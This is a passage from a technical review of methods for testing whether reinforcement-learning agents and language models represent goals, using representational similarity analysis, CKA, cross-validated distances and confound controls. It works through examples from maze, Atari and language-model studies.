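The two groupings overlapped little, with a correlation of 0.11. Only 2.4% of pairs of states were MDP-symmetric, while 30% shared the best action. Of the MDP-symmetric pairs, 62% also shared the best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared the best action were MDP-symmetric. This overlap was bound to make the DQN network show some similarity between states with the same best action, but it can't explain the PPO network's grouping.

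Halvagal and colleagues attribute the difference to what each algorithm optimises. DQN has to estimate values, and in this maze the value function groups states the same way as the homomorphism, so the maze can't show whether the DQN network encoded the structure of the task or only the value of each state. PPO's critic shared the network's earlier layers, but its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and the researchers conclude that the training signal from the policy dominated.

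DQN and PPO also collect data differently. DQN stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To separate the two explanations, the team trained a third network with deep SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. The SARSA network grouped states by MDP symmetry, like DQN. This comparison used a smaller maze with random starting points, and SARSA received extra reward for getting closer to the goal. The extra reward may have encouraged that grouping, because MDP-symmetric states are equally far from the goal.

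The contrast was weaker in two other tasks. Neither has a known exact homomorphism, so the researchers used mirror images as a stand-in for MDP symmetry. In Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, both networks represented states with the same action similarly, but only DQN also showed raised similarity between mirrored states. In the video game Pong, DQN showed slightly raised similarity between mirrored states. PPO showed raised similarity between states with the same action, but only in its late layers.

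### Does the grouping help with a new game?

Halvagal and colleagues expected the DQN grouping to transfer better to new tasks with similar symmetries. They trained networks on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another. The table compares their average scores at the end of training on the second game with those of networks trained only on that game.

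| First game | Second game | DQN: without → with the first game | PPO: without → with the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

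DQN did better with earlier training in four of the six cases, was unchanged in one, and lost half its score when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. The researchers suggest the score fell because the symmetry is vertical in one game and horizontal in the other. But Breakout has the same kind of symmetry as Space Invaders, and moving from Breakout to Pong helped slightly. PPO improved only when it moved from Pong to Space Invaders, where it gained more than DQN did. A variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns improved in four cases and got worse in two.

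Each figure comes from three seeds, and many of the changes are small compared with the variation between runs. The benefit disappeared in a single-seed experiment with 200 million steps on the first game. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between grouping and transfer as a correlation. To test for causation, one could train PPO with an added objective that encourages MDP symmetry and check whether it transfers better.

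### What the maze study means for goals

From the matrices alone, a reader could mistake the PPO agent for a reactive one and credit the DQN agent with understanding the maze, yet both reached the goal equally well. The matrices of an agent and a control trained with different algorithms can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to goals. The long-horizon, short-horizon and other-goal agents should all use the same algorithm, and a general claim should hold for both a value-based algorithm and a policy-gradient one.

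The study didn't test whether either network encoded the identity of its goal. The labyrinth had one fixed goal, so a goal matrix over its states would contain only zeros. The two groupings also depend on the goal's location, since moving the goal would change both the best actions and the values.

Halvagal and colleagues say their analysis assumes each observation corresponds to one state. That assumption fails for recurrent agents and for tasks with hidden information, which are the cases where an agent has to remember a goal it cannot see. They also list as limitations their reliance on cosine similarity, the small number of algorithms, and the lack of a theory that predicts which symmetries an algorithm will produce. They describe only one network per algorithm in the main maze, although the smaller maze and the other games support the contrast between algorithms.

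Their last experiment used a finished language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They described a 15-node version of the maze in six text formats and recorded the model's activity for each starting node. In every format, states with the same best action produced similar activity. MDP-symmetric states produced more similar activity than states at the same maze depth, but only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree or, to a lesser extent, listed its connections in order. So the prompt format can also change whether the same network looks structured or reactive.

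### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

That experiment didn't include an earlier version of the model for comparison, so it couldn't show what reinforcement learning had done. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do compare language models before and after reinforcement learning, often with supervised fine-tuning as a control. Most measure how much the models changed.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled comparisons. The researchers trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, then repeated this with a second base model. They compared the models using a sparse crosscoder, which describes the activity of several models with one shared set of features. They found that supervised fine-tuning created many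 features specific to the new model and discarded many old ones, while the changes from reinforcement learning were smaller and more gradual.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the reinforcement-trained models' better results on other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model across five sets of questions. There were 50 such features in one model and 16 in the other. Setting them to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, and increasing them made the base models succeed on 12.5% to 56%. However, the trained models started with all of these questions right and the base models with all of them wrong, so any change could only lower the trained models' scores and raise the base models'. The questions were also multiple-choice, so even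 an arbitrary disturbance would turn some wrong answers into right ones. The effects went in the same direction on two further sets of questions. The features may help the model answer questions, but the experiment does not show that they represent an outcome the model pursues.

Other studies agree that reinforcement learning changes less:

- *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found minimal movement along the main directions of activity after reinforcement learning, and larger shifts after supervised fine-tuning.
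- *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement on science questions shared more of its important attention heads (components that move information between words) with the base model than a supervised one did.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed the same features through 13 checkpoints. Most of the change was in about ten of them, and it was largest near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the scaffolding of reasoning.

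Chen and colleagues warn that small changes can go undetected. They trained their model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Accuracy on the task improved, but none of the five trained models was further from the base model than the two most different trained models were from each other. They treat this as a failure to detect a change, since all the runs could still have changed in the same way.

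The right model to compare against also depends on the order of training. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning largely kept the geometry from the supervised stage. The final version of such a model should be compared with the supervised fine-tuned version, because a comparison with the original base model would attribute changes from both stages to reinforcement learning.

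Two studies come closer to goals, though both are about value. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built conversations in which a model guesses a hidden writing rule and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. They averaged the model's activity before and after its text satisfied the rule, then subtracted the first average from the second. The resulting direction also tracked the model's confidence in mathematics problems, and pushing activity along it made the model less likely to change course. They then trained 50 copies to prefer a particular word, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The preferred word scored highest along this direction in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% afterwards. Training had changed the model's internal indication of how well things were going, which is different from encoding what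 it was trying to reach.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) trained models on a maze whose rewarded and punished outcomes were marked by symbols with no obvious good or bad associations. After training, the difference between activity on rewarded and punished paths worked as a general signal of how well the model was doing relative to its goals, though like any estimate of value, it didn't identify a goal. Pushing activity along this direction towards the punished end made models backtrack, refuse and express uncertainty, even in tasks unrelated to the maze. These effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, and the same direction had similar effects in models that had never trained on the maze. Without those two comparisons, an investigator could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning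 had created the signal.

Arghal and colleagues looked for multistep plans in the language model they had tested in grid mazes. A small trained readout predicted the model's next move from its activations with 66.5% accuracy. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. But the researchers studied one fully trained model, so the plans could have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

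None of these comparisons tests whether reinforcement learning gives a language model a representation of a particular distant outcome. A suitable experiment would train several copies of one checkpoint by reinforcement learning on the same maze, giving each copy different cues for the same destinations. Other copies would learn by supervised fine-tuning or with a short horizon. The prompt would identify the destination only through the cue, and the recordings would come from later steps at which every copy had the same text in its context. Because a language model can normally read the cue in its earlier text, the experiment would also have to remove the cue from that text and give the model another form of memory.

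## Computing dissimilarities and comparing matrices

After recording the networks in the test states, the investigator turns the recordings into a score for each hypothesis. Several choices affect that score, and some can reverse the conclusion, so it is best to make them before seeing any results.

### Layer and moment

The corridor with two arms is useful for checking the recordings. If the visual encoder produces different patterns for A1 and B1, the two images differ in some way the investigator missed.

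A recurrent layer in a long short-term memory network has two sets of activations: the memory cells and the output that the gates pass to the rest of the network. The cells could encode the goal from position 1 while the output encodes it only at position 3, when the agent turns. Recording only the output would then make the goal seem to appear two steps later than it did.

A recurrent network's activity depends on everything the agent has observed since its memory was last reset. "Position 1 after a cue for A" therefore covers many network states, since the agent walks straight on in some episodes and hesitates first in others. Researchers usually run many episodes, average the activity for each test state, and treat the variation between episodes as noise. The A and B episodes need the same mix of histories, or a difference in waiting time could be mistaken for a difference in goal.

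The investigator also has to choose whether to align episodes by position, by steps since the cue, or by steps before the turn. In the cursor task of Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues, grouping by time step instead of by square changed the correlations considerably. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to handle time: computing a matrix at every time step, or picking a few phases, which requires far fewer tests.

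### Centring

Many networks have units that are active in every state. Suppose two units respond 10 and 11 in one state, and 11 and 10 in another. The cosine similarity of these patterns is 0.995, so they look almost identical. If the investigator first subtracts each unit's average over the two states, the patterns become (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the cosine similarity is −1. The straight-line distance is 1.41 before and after the subtraction, because subtracting the same averages from both patterns doesn't change the difference between them.

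Centring makes cosine and correlation measures more sensitive, but it also makes them depend on which states are in the set. Centring separately at each position is a mistake when there are only two states per position, even though it removes the large effect of position. The centred patterns for A1 and B1 would be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, even if the original difference was tiny and due only to sampling.

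### Measures of dissimilarity

For patterns *x* and *y*, whose averages over units are $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, three common measures are

$$d_{\text{corr}} = 1-\frac{(x-\bar x)\cdot(y-\bar y)}{\lVert x-\bar x\rVert\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert}, \qquad d_{\text{cos}} = 1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}, \qquad d_{\text{Euc}} = \lVert x-y\rVert$$

Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of each pattern. Correlation distance ignores strength and also the pattern's average over units. Euclidean distance ignores neither. The choice can reverse which of two patterns is closer to (1, 2, 3):

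| Compared with (1, 2, 3) | Correlation distance | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 0 | 0 | 3.74 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.29 | 2.83 |

Each value in the pattern (2, 4, 6) is twice the corresponding value in (1, 2, 3), so it is closer to (1, 2, 3) than the other pattern is by correlation, but farther away by Euclidean distance.

The earlier horizon estimate depends on strength because it takes the ratio of two Euclidean distances to be γ². When γ is 0.9, the cosine distances between the A and B states' successor features are 0.18 at position 1 and 0.45 at position 3. Their ratio is 0.40, so applying the formula to them would give a discount factor of 0.63 and a horizon of about three steps instead of ten.

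Van den Bosch and colleagues point out another problem with correlation distance. Two states that barely affect a layer produce patterns of mostly noise, which have a correlation near 0 and therefore a distance near 1. The layer then seems to separate the states, although no readout could tell them apart. Correlation distance also subtracts each pattern's average over units, which makes more sense for brain scans, where each voxel already averages many neurons, than for an artificial network, where all the units are available.

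### Noise and cross-validation

Averages over a limited number of episodes are inexact, which inflates the distances between them. Two states with identical true patterns will have slightly different averages, so the measured distance between them is above zero.

The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis", avoids this bias. The investigator splits the episodes into *M* independent batches, computes the difference between the two states in each batch, and multiplies differences only from different batches:

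$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\left(x_i^{m}-x_j^{m}\right)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\left(x_i^{n}-x_j^{n}\right)$$

Here $x_i^m$ is the average pattern for state *i* in batch *m*, and Σ is the covariance of the noise across units. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to directions in which activity varies a lot between episodes of the same state.

Suppose there are two units and two batches, and the noise is equal and independent across units, so that Σ is the identity matrix and drops out. If the difference between A1 and B1 is (1, 2) in the first batch and (2, −1) in the second, the ordinary squared distance between their averages over both batches is 2.5. The cross-validated distance is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, because the difference in one batch has no component along the difference in the other. If the differences were (2, 1) and (1, 2), the ordinary distance would be 4.5 and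 the cross-validated distance 4.

Cross-validated distances can be negative, and investigators should keep the negative values because replacing them with zeros would reintroduce bias. These distances also vary more than distances computed without cross-validation. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) reports that cross-validating across two batches doubles the variance when the true distance is zero, but the increase shrinks as the number of batches grows. With a simulated agent, investigators can run as many batches as time allows.

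The bias does the most harm when it differs between pairs of states. If a unit's activity has a variance of 1 across episodes, noise adds 0.04 to the squared difference in its mean activity between two states with 50 episodes each, but 0.22 if one of the states has only five. Rare states, such as those where the wall colour doesn't match the goal, will then seem unusually distinct.

Shared noise can even produce false evidence of a goal. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no signal, only noise that was slightly correlated (0.15) between neighbouring conditions. They compared two hypotheses, one pairing condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The first hypothesis won in 76.8% of the simulations when they used ordinary distances and a Pearson correlation, but each hypothesis won half the time when they used cross-validated distances.

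In the corridor, A1, A2 and A3 come from the same episodes. Any irrelevant information that stays in the agent's memory throughout an episode will make those three averages more alike, and will do the same for B1, B2 and B3, producing the same pattern as the goal matrix. Cross-validation removes this artefact as long as each episode belongs entirely to one batch.

When it includes the covariance, crossnobis distance is well suited to measuring how well a linear readout could tell two states apart. It is less suited to measuring how much of the network's activity depends on the goal, because it rescales that activity.

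### Comparing two matrices

The next step is to compare the entries above the diagonal of the measured matrix with the corresponding entries of each predicted matrix. Cosine similarity uses the raw values and treats zero as meaningful. Pearson correlation first subtracts the average from each set of entries, so adding a constant to every entry in a set doesn't change the result. Rank correlation uses only how the entries rank by size.

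Predicted matrices made of 0s and 1s contain many ties, and the usual rank correlations favour hypotheses that predict ties. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a version called ρₐ, which gives the average result of breaking the ties at random. ρₐ also lowers the highest score such hypotheses can reach. Even if every within-goal distance in the corridor is smaller than every between-goal distance, the goal matrix scores 0.72, compared with 0.85 under the usual Spearman correlation. A hypothesis with graded predictions could reach 1, so its raw score is not directly comparable with that of the goal matrix.

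All of these measures treat the entries as separate pieces of evidence, but the A1–B1 and A1–B2 distances both depend on the recording of A1. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that two estimated distances with one state in common have a correlation of 0.25 when the noise is independent and the true distances are zero. Their whitened cosine similarity corrects for this:

$$r_w=\frac{d^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{\left(d^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}d\right)\left(m^{\mathsf T}V^{-1}m\right)}}$$

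where *d* lists the measured squared distances, *m* lists the predicted ones, and *V* describes how the errors in the distances vary together. The correction matters more in larger designs. With 40 states, errors that raise or lower all the distances together have 40 times the variance of errors in most other directions.

Researchers who study artificial networks more often use linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks. If *X* and *Y* hold the activations of two networks, with one row per state and each unit's average subtracted, then

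$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The two methods are nearly the same. Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that linear CKA equals the whitened cosine similarity if the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean ones and the noise is independent and equal across states. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that centring the rows and columns of the two squared-distance matrices and then taking their cosine similarity also gives CKA.

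The corridor shows how much centring matters. The table compares the goal matrix with three others, treating their entries as squared distances. The last matrix comes from the mixed network in the earlier example.

| Compared with the goal matrix | Cosine | Pearson | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.58 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Next action | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Position plus a quarter of goal | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.26 |

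Every goal occurs at every position in this design, so goal and position are independent, but only CKA gives them a score of 0. CKA also gives different scores to the last two rows, which Pearson correlation does not distinguish.

A positive CKA score is still weak evidence by itself. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that whitened cosine scores are often close to 1 for most hypotheses, and they suggest including a null matrix in which all states are equally far apart. Against the network in the last row, the null matrix scores 0.73, far above the goal matrix's score. That network does encode the goal, but the goal is a poor description of the network as a whole.

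Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Some alternatives are unaffected by uneven stretching too, but Kornblith and colleagues show that they can't find meaningful similarities when a network has more units than there are test states, which will be true of nearly every small designed set. More generally, the choice of similarity function determines which transformations do not affect an analysis (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023).

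*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) applies CKA to recurrent networks and finds that networks trained on the same task cluster by architecture, which is another reason to give comparison networks the agent's architecture. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that recording only some of the units biases CKA. Investigators can avoid this bias in an artificial network by recording every unit.

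### Choosing a combination

Van den Bosch and colleagues base the choice on whether the hypotheses predict the relative sizes of the distances or only their order, whether the noise is independent and equal across states, and whether there are repeated recordings of each state. If the noise is uneven and there are no repeats, even the order of the distances is unreliable, and they advise changing the experiment.

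For most agents, repeats are easy to obtain and the noise is probably uneven, which favors crossnobis distances. These can be compared using a whitened cosine if the hypotheses predict the distances' relative sizes, or ρₐ if they predict only their order. In *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) ran simulations with a known right answer and found that the whitened cosine distinguished between hypotheses best. Rank correlations did about as well as the unwhitened measures or better, so assuming that the hypotheses predict only order loses little.

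Measures can also be judged by how well they track networks' behavior. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks on 20 sets of images. For each pair of networks, they measured how similar the activations were and how similarly the networks classified the images, then correlated the two similarities across pairs.

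| Measure | How it compares two networks | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Rotates one set of patterns to fit the other | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | As above | 0.66 |
| RSA | Correlation distances, compared by rank | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts one network's units from the other's | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | Finds the weighted sums that correlate best | 0.22 |

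This is a reason to prefer measures that preserve the overall arrangement of the patterns. The gap between CKA and RSA also shows that details of the method affect the result, since the two would have been identical if RSA had used squared Euclidean distances, centring and a cosine comparison.

The results are less informative about agents with different goals. Some of the 19 networks were untrained and behaved very differently from the trained ones, so a measure could score well by separating these two groups without detecting finer differences. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied such coarse distinctions. They also defined behaviour as the output of a linear readout that they trained on each network's activations, and a different readout might have changed the ranking.

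### Several predicted matrices at once

Suppose a network's matrix has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal matrix and 0.7 with a matrix of input similarity, and those two predicted matrices have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Much of the apparent match with the goal may come from the input. The partial correlation estimates what remains:

$$r_{ng\cdot i}=\frac{r_{ng}-r_{ni}\,r_{gi}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ni}^2)(1-r_{gi}^2)}}=\frac{0.5-0.7\times0.6}{\sqrt{0.51\times0.64}}=0.14$$

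where *n*, *g* and *i* stand for network, goal and input. Regression on both matrices gives the same picture in another form. The standardised weights are 0.625 for input and 0.125 for goal, and adding the goal raises the share of variance explained from 49% to 50%.

Controlling for a competing matrix can also reveal a goal. For the network whose dissimilarity matrix equals the position matrix plus a quarter of the goal matrix, regression on both matrices recovers the weights of 1 and 0.25 exactly, and the partial correlation with the goal matrix, controlling for position, is 1.

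Regression works best with squared Euclidean distances, including crossnobis. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that squared distances add up when a network encodes two properties in directions at right angles, so a weighted sum of predicted matrices describes a network that could exist. The weights should not be negative, because encoding an extra property can't reduce the distance between two states. If there are many weights, the investigator should fit them on some states and test them on others, because a more flexible combination will always fit the training states better.

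Partial correlation removes only what the control matrix captures. Suppose a network encodes only its input, and the true input matrix has a correlation of 0.6 with the goal matrix. The investigator doesn't know which features of the input the network uses, so they use pixel differences as the control, and these have a correlation of 0.8 with the true input matrix. If the pixel matrix's errors are unrelated to the goal, it will have a correlation of 0.48 with the goal matrix. The partial correlation between network and goal will then be 0.41, even though the network doesn't encode the goal.

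For this reason, matched pairs of states give more convincing evidence than statistical control. The average cross-validated distance over pairs like A1 and B1 should be zero if the network doesn't distinguish the goals, and this test needs no control matrix.

### How certain is the score?

The 2,048 images in the study by Lindsay and colleagues form 2,096,128 pairs. If those pairs were independent, a correlation of 0.0014 would be statistically significant (p < 0.05). But each image appears in 2,047 pairs, so one unusual image affects thousands of entries.

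The remedy is to resample states instead of pairs. In a bootstrap, the investigator draws 2,048 states at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then rebuilds both matrices and recalculates the score. The spread of scores over many draws estimates the uncertainty. The published version of the inference paper, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), leaves out any pair made up of a state and its own copy, because every hypothesis correctly predicts a distance of zero for it. An agent's states within an episode depend on each other, so resampling whole episodes is safer.

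Sometimes the analysis includes every state, so there is no wider population of states to generalize to. This is true of the corridor, which has six states. The uncertainty then comes from the episodes and the training seeds. The 2021 version of the paper gives a similar example, a study of finger movements that included all five fingers.

Networks trained from different random seeds correspond to the human or animal subjects in neuroscience. If the claim is about a kind of agent, the simplest analysis is to compute one score per network and apply a *t*-test across networks. To compare two hypotheses, the investigator computes the difference between their scores in each network and tests these differences across networks. This supports a conclusion about new seeds, but only for the same states.

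Generalising to new seeds and new states together takes more care, because resampling both at once counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{states}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the true variances are 4 for seeds, 9 for states and 1 for noise, or 14 in total. Resampling only seeds gives 4 + 1 = 5, resampling only states gives 9 + 1 = 10, and resampling both gives 4 + 9 + 3 = 16. The corrected estimate is 2 × (5 + 10) − 16 = 14.

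In the 2021 simulations, these estimates were fairly accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 conditions, but few projects train 20 agents. With five agents, a bootstrap over seeds underestimates the variance by about a fifth, which makes results look more certain than they are.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test shuffles the state labels, moving each row of the dissimilarity matrix together with its column, and checks how often the shuffled labels score as well as the real ones. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses this test on brain scans from only four people, too few to support conclusions about people in general. For agents, the test can likewise show that the match in the tested networks is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that newly trained networks would match too.

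If goals and views are correlated, shuffling the goal labels freely across all states breaks that correlation. The representations of a network that encodes only the view can then match the true goal labels better than the shuffled ones. Swapping goal labels only between states with the same view and next action preserves the correlation.

Small designs may allow too few shuffles to produce a low p value. The six corridor states can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p value can't be lower than 0.1. In the version with two goals, two wall colours and three positions, swapping A and B only within each combination of colour and position gives 32 distinct goal matrices, so the lowest possible p value is about 0.03.

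### Noise ceilings

Even a correct hypothesis won't score 1 if networks from different seeds have different matrices. A noise ceiling estimates the best score such a hypothesis could reach. For the upper bound, the investigator puts all the networks' matrices on the same scale, averages them, and compares each matrix with the average. For the lower bound, the investigator compares each matrix with the average of the others.

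If the matrices of five networks correlate at 0.6 with one another, the ceiling lies between 0.72 and 0.82. A goal matrix that scores 0.7 would then explain nearly all of the shared structure, while a score of 0.4 would leave much of it unexplained. However, several rival hypotheses can reach the ceiling, as all six networks in the study by Golan and colleagues nearly did on the evenly spaced faces.

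In neuroscience, a low noise ceiling often means that the recordings are noisy. For artificial networks with plenty of recorded episodes, it more likely means that the networks solved the task in different ways. An average score may then not describe any of them, so the investigator should report each network separately.

### Many layers and moments

An investigator who compares four layers at ten moments runs 40 tests. If the agent has no long-horizon goal, two of them will reach p < 0.05 on average. Dividing the threshold by 40 gives 0.00125, which guards against false positives but is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers and moments give similar results. A permutation test can account for this similarity. For each shuffle, the investigator applies the same new labels to all 40 matrices and keeps only the highest score. The highest score from the unshuffled data must then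 exceed 95% of these maximum scores.

The toolbox of van den Bosch and colleagues adjusts for the number of hypotheses compared, but correcting across time points requires other software. Researchers can also choose the layer and moment using some of the trained networks and run the test on the rest. Trying more dissimilarity measures also increases the number of tests, so three measures on all 40 combinations make 120 tests.

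### What to report

A report of such a test should state:

- the layer, the type of activation and the moment, and whether they belong to the actor or the critic
- the number of test states, episodes per state and training seeds, and how the episodes were lined up and averaged
- the centring, the dissimilarity measure, and whether it was cross-validated
- the measure used to compare matrices, and the highest score each hypothesis could reach
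- all the predicted matrices and the correlations between them
- the scores of the rival hypotheses and the null matrix, and the result for the goal after controlling for the rivals
- the average distance for pairs that differ only in goal
- what was resampled or shuffled, and the noise ceiling
- every layer, moment and measure tried, including those that showed nothing, and the correction applied

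## How task statistics can be mistaken for goals

A network will match the goal matrix whenever it encodes anything that divides the test states the way the goals do, even if what it encodes isn't a goal. Good statistics can't rule this out, because they only show that the match isn't due to chance.

A hypothetical courier agent with a recurrent memory delivers orders in a simulated office. A sign at the front desk names the kitchen or the workshop, then disappears, and the agent walks to the named room. Its trips to the two rooms may differ in much more than the destination. The agent may see different floors, travel at different times, spend longer in different parts of the building and expect different rewards.

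### Inputs that already cluster by goal

Suppose the kitchen wing has tiles and the workshop wing has bare concrete. Two images from kitchen trips will then usually be more alike than one from a kitchen trip and one from a workshop trip. Any layer that preserves some of the similarity between images will fit the goal matrix. Even an untrained layer may fit it, because random weights tend to turn similar images into similar activity.

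Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how strong this effect can be. They gave 20 small photographs to several versions of ResNet-18, an image-classification network, and compared activity in the first layer. They had made two of the versions by adding random noise to every weight of a trained network. The CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original trained network and a copy with further training.

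Their correction subtracts the part of each network's matrix that the inputs predict:

$$K' = K-\hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(K^0_{ij}\right)^2}$$

where *K* is the network's matrix and *K*⁰ is the same kind of matrix computed from the raw inputs. Suppose three pairs of states have input dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 3, and network dissimilarities of 3, 1 and 3. Then α̂ is 13/11, or 1.18, and the corrected values are 1.82, −0.18 and −0.55. The first pair stands out, because the network separates it far more than its inputs would predict. After the correction, the scrambled networks scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

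The correction worked less well in deeper layers. At each of eight depths, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on one collection of photographs with a network trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs were more alike than scrambled networks were to each other. With noise-scrambled networks as the baseline, ordinary CKA identified nearly all the trained pairs at the first two depths and none after that, while corrected CKA identified all of them at the first four depths and none after that. Ordinary RSA identified 18% at the first depth and none after that, while corrected RSA identified all of them at the first two.

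Cui and colleagues suggest that in deep layers the influence of the input may not simply add to other influences. The two photograph collections also contain different classes, so the deep layers may really have differed. Either way, there is little evidence that the correction works in late layers, where researchers are most likely to look for goals. Like partial correlation, the correction removes only the input features that the investigator measured. For a recurrent agent, those features would have to include earlier images as well as the current one.

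If the inputs explain why the trained agent's representations match the goal matrix, the raw images and an untrained copy of the agent should match it about as well. The best check is to compare states with the same recent images but different goals, since a layer that only passes on its recent inputs can't separate them.

A shuffled control is also worth running. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that shuffling real neural data barely changed ordinary CKA scores, even though it broke the link between stimuli and responses. Only a debiased version of CKA gave positive scores specifically for stimulus-driven responses.

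### Different features with the same matrix

Two systems can also use entirely different features of the input and still produce similar matrices. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with two systems that judge how similar pairs of points on a plane are. One uses the distance between the points, and the other uses the angle between their directions from the origin.

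The points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1) in the first data set, and around (1, 1) and (8, 8) in the second. The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both sets, so the distance-based system separates the clusters in both. The cosine of the angle between the centres is 0.25 in the first set but 1 in the second, where both centres lie in the same direction from the origin. The angle-based system therefore separates the clusters only in the first set. The two systems' matrices correlated strongly on the first set and weakly on the second, although neither system had changed.

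The researchers then trained image-classification networks on photographs from ten categories. One network learned from ordinary photographs. The others learned from photographs that each had a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely on the pixel alone.

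In one condition, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the first network's dissimilarities between categories. When the test photographs included the pixels, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the first network was close to the noise ceiling. Scores were much lower when the positions didn't match or when the test photographs lacked the pixels.

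Dujmović and colleagues also compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They used 3,200 images in eight categories and trained the networks to rely on a small white patch. When the patches were suitably placed, these networks matched the recordings as well as a network that had learned from natural images.

A confound may only need to follow the same broad hierarchy as the categories to produce a high similarity score. In another experiment, the researchers placed the pixels without using any brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and, within those, the pixels for faces near each other. The resulting networks matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. In the courier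 example, if the kitchen and the café are in one wing and the workshop and the store are in another, then floor, lighting and wall colour could all follow the same hierarchy as the destinations.

These experiments show that confounds can produce high scores, but not that they did so in earlier studies. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found a real confound in the macaque data. Much of networks' success at predicting the recordings came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. However, they measured predictive accuracy and did not use RSA.

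Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing a system with matrices derived from clear hypotheses, and they recommend controlled experiments and stimuli for which rival models make different predictions. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues likewise say that researchers need to manipulate the images to remove the confounds.

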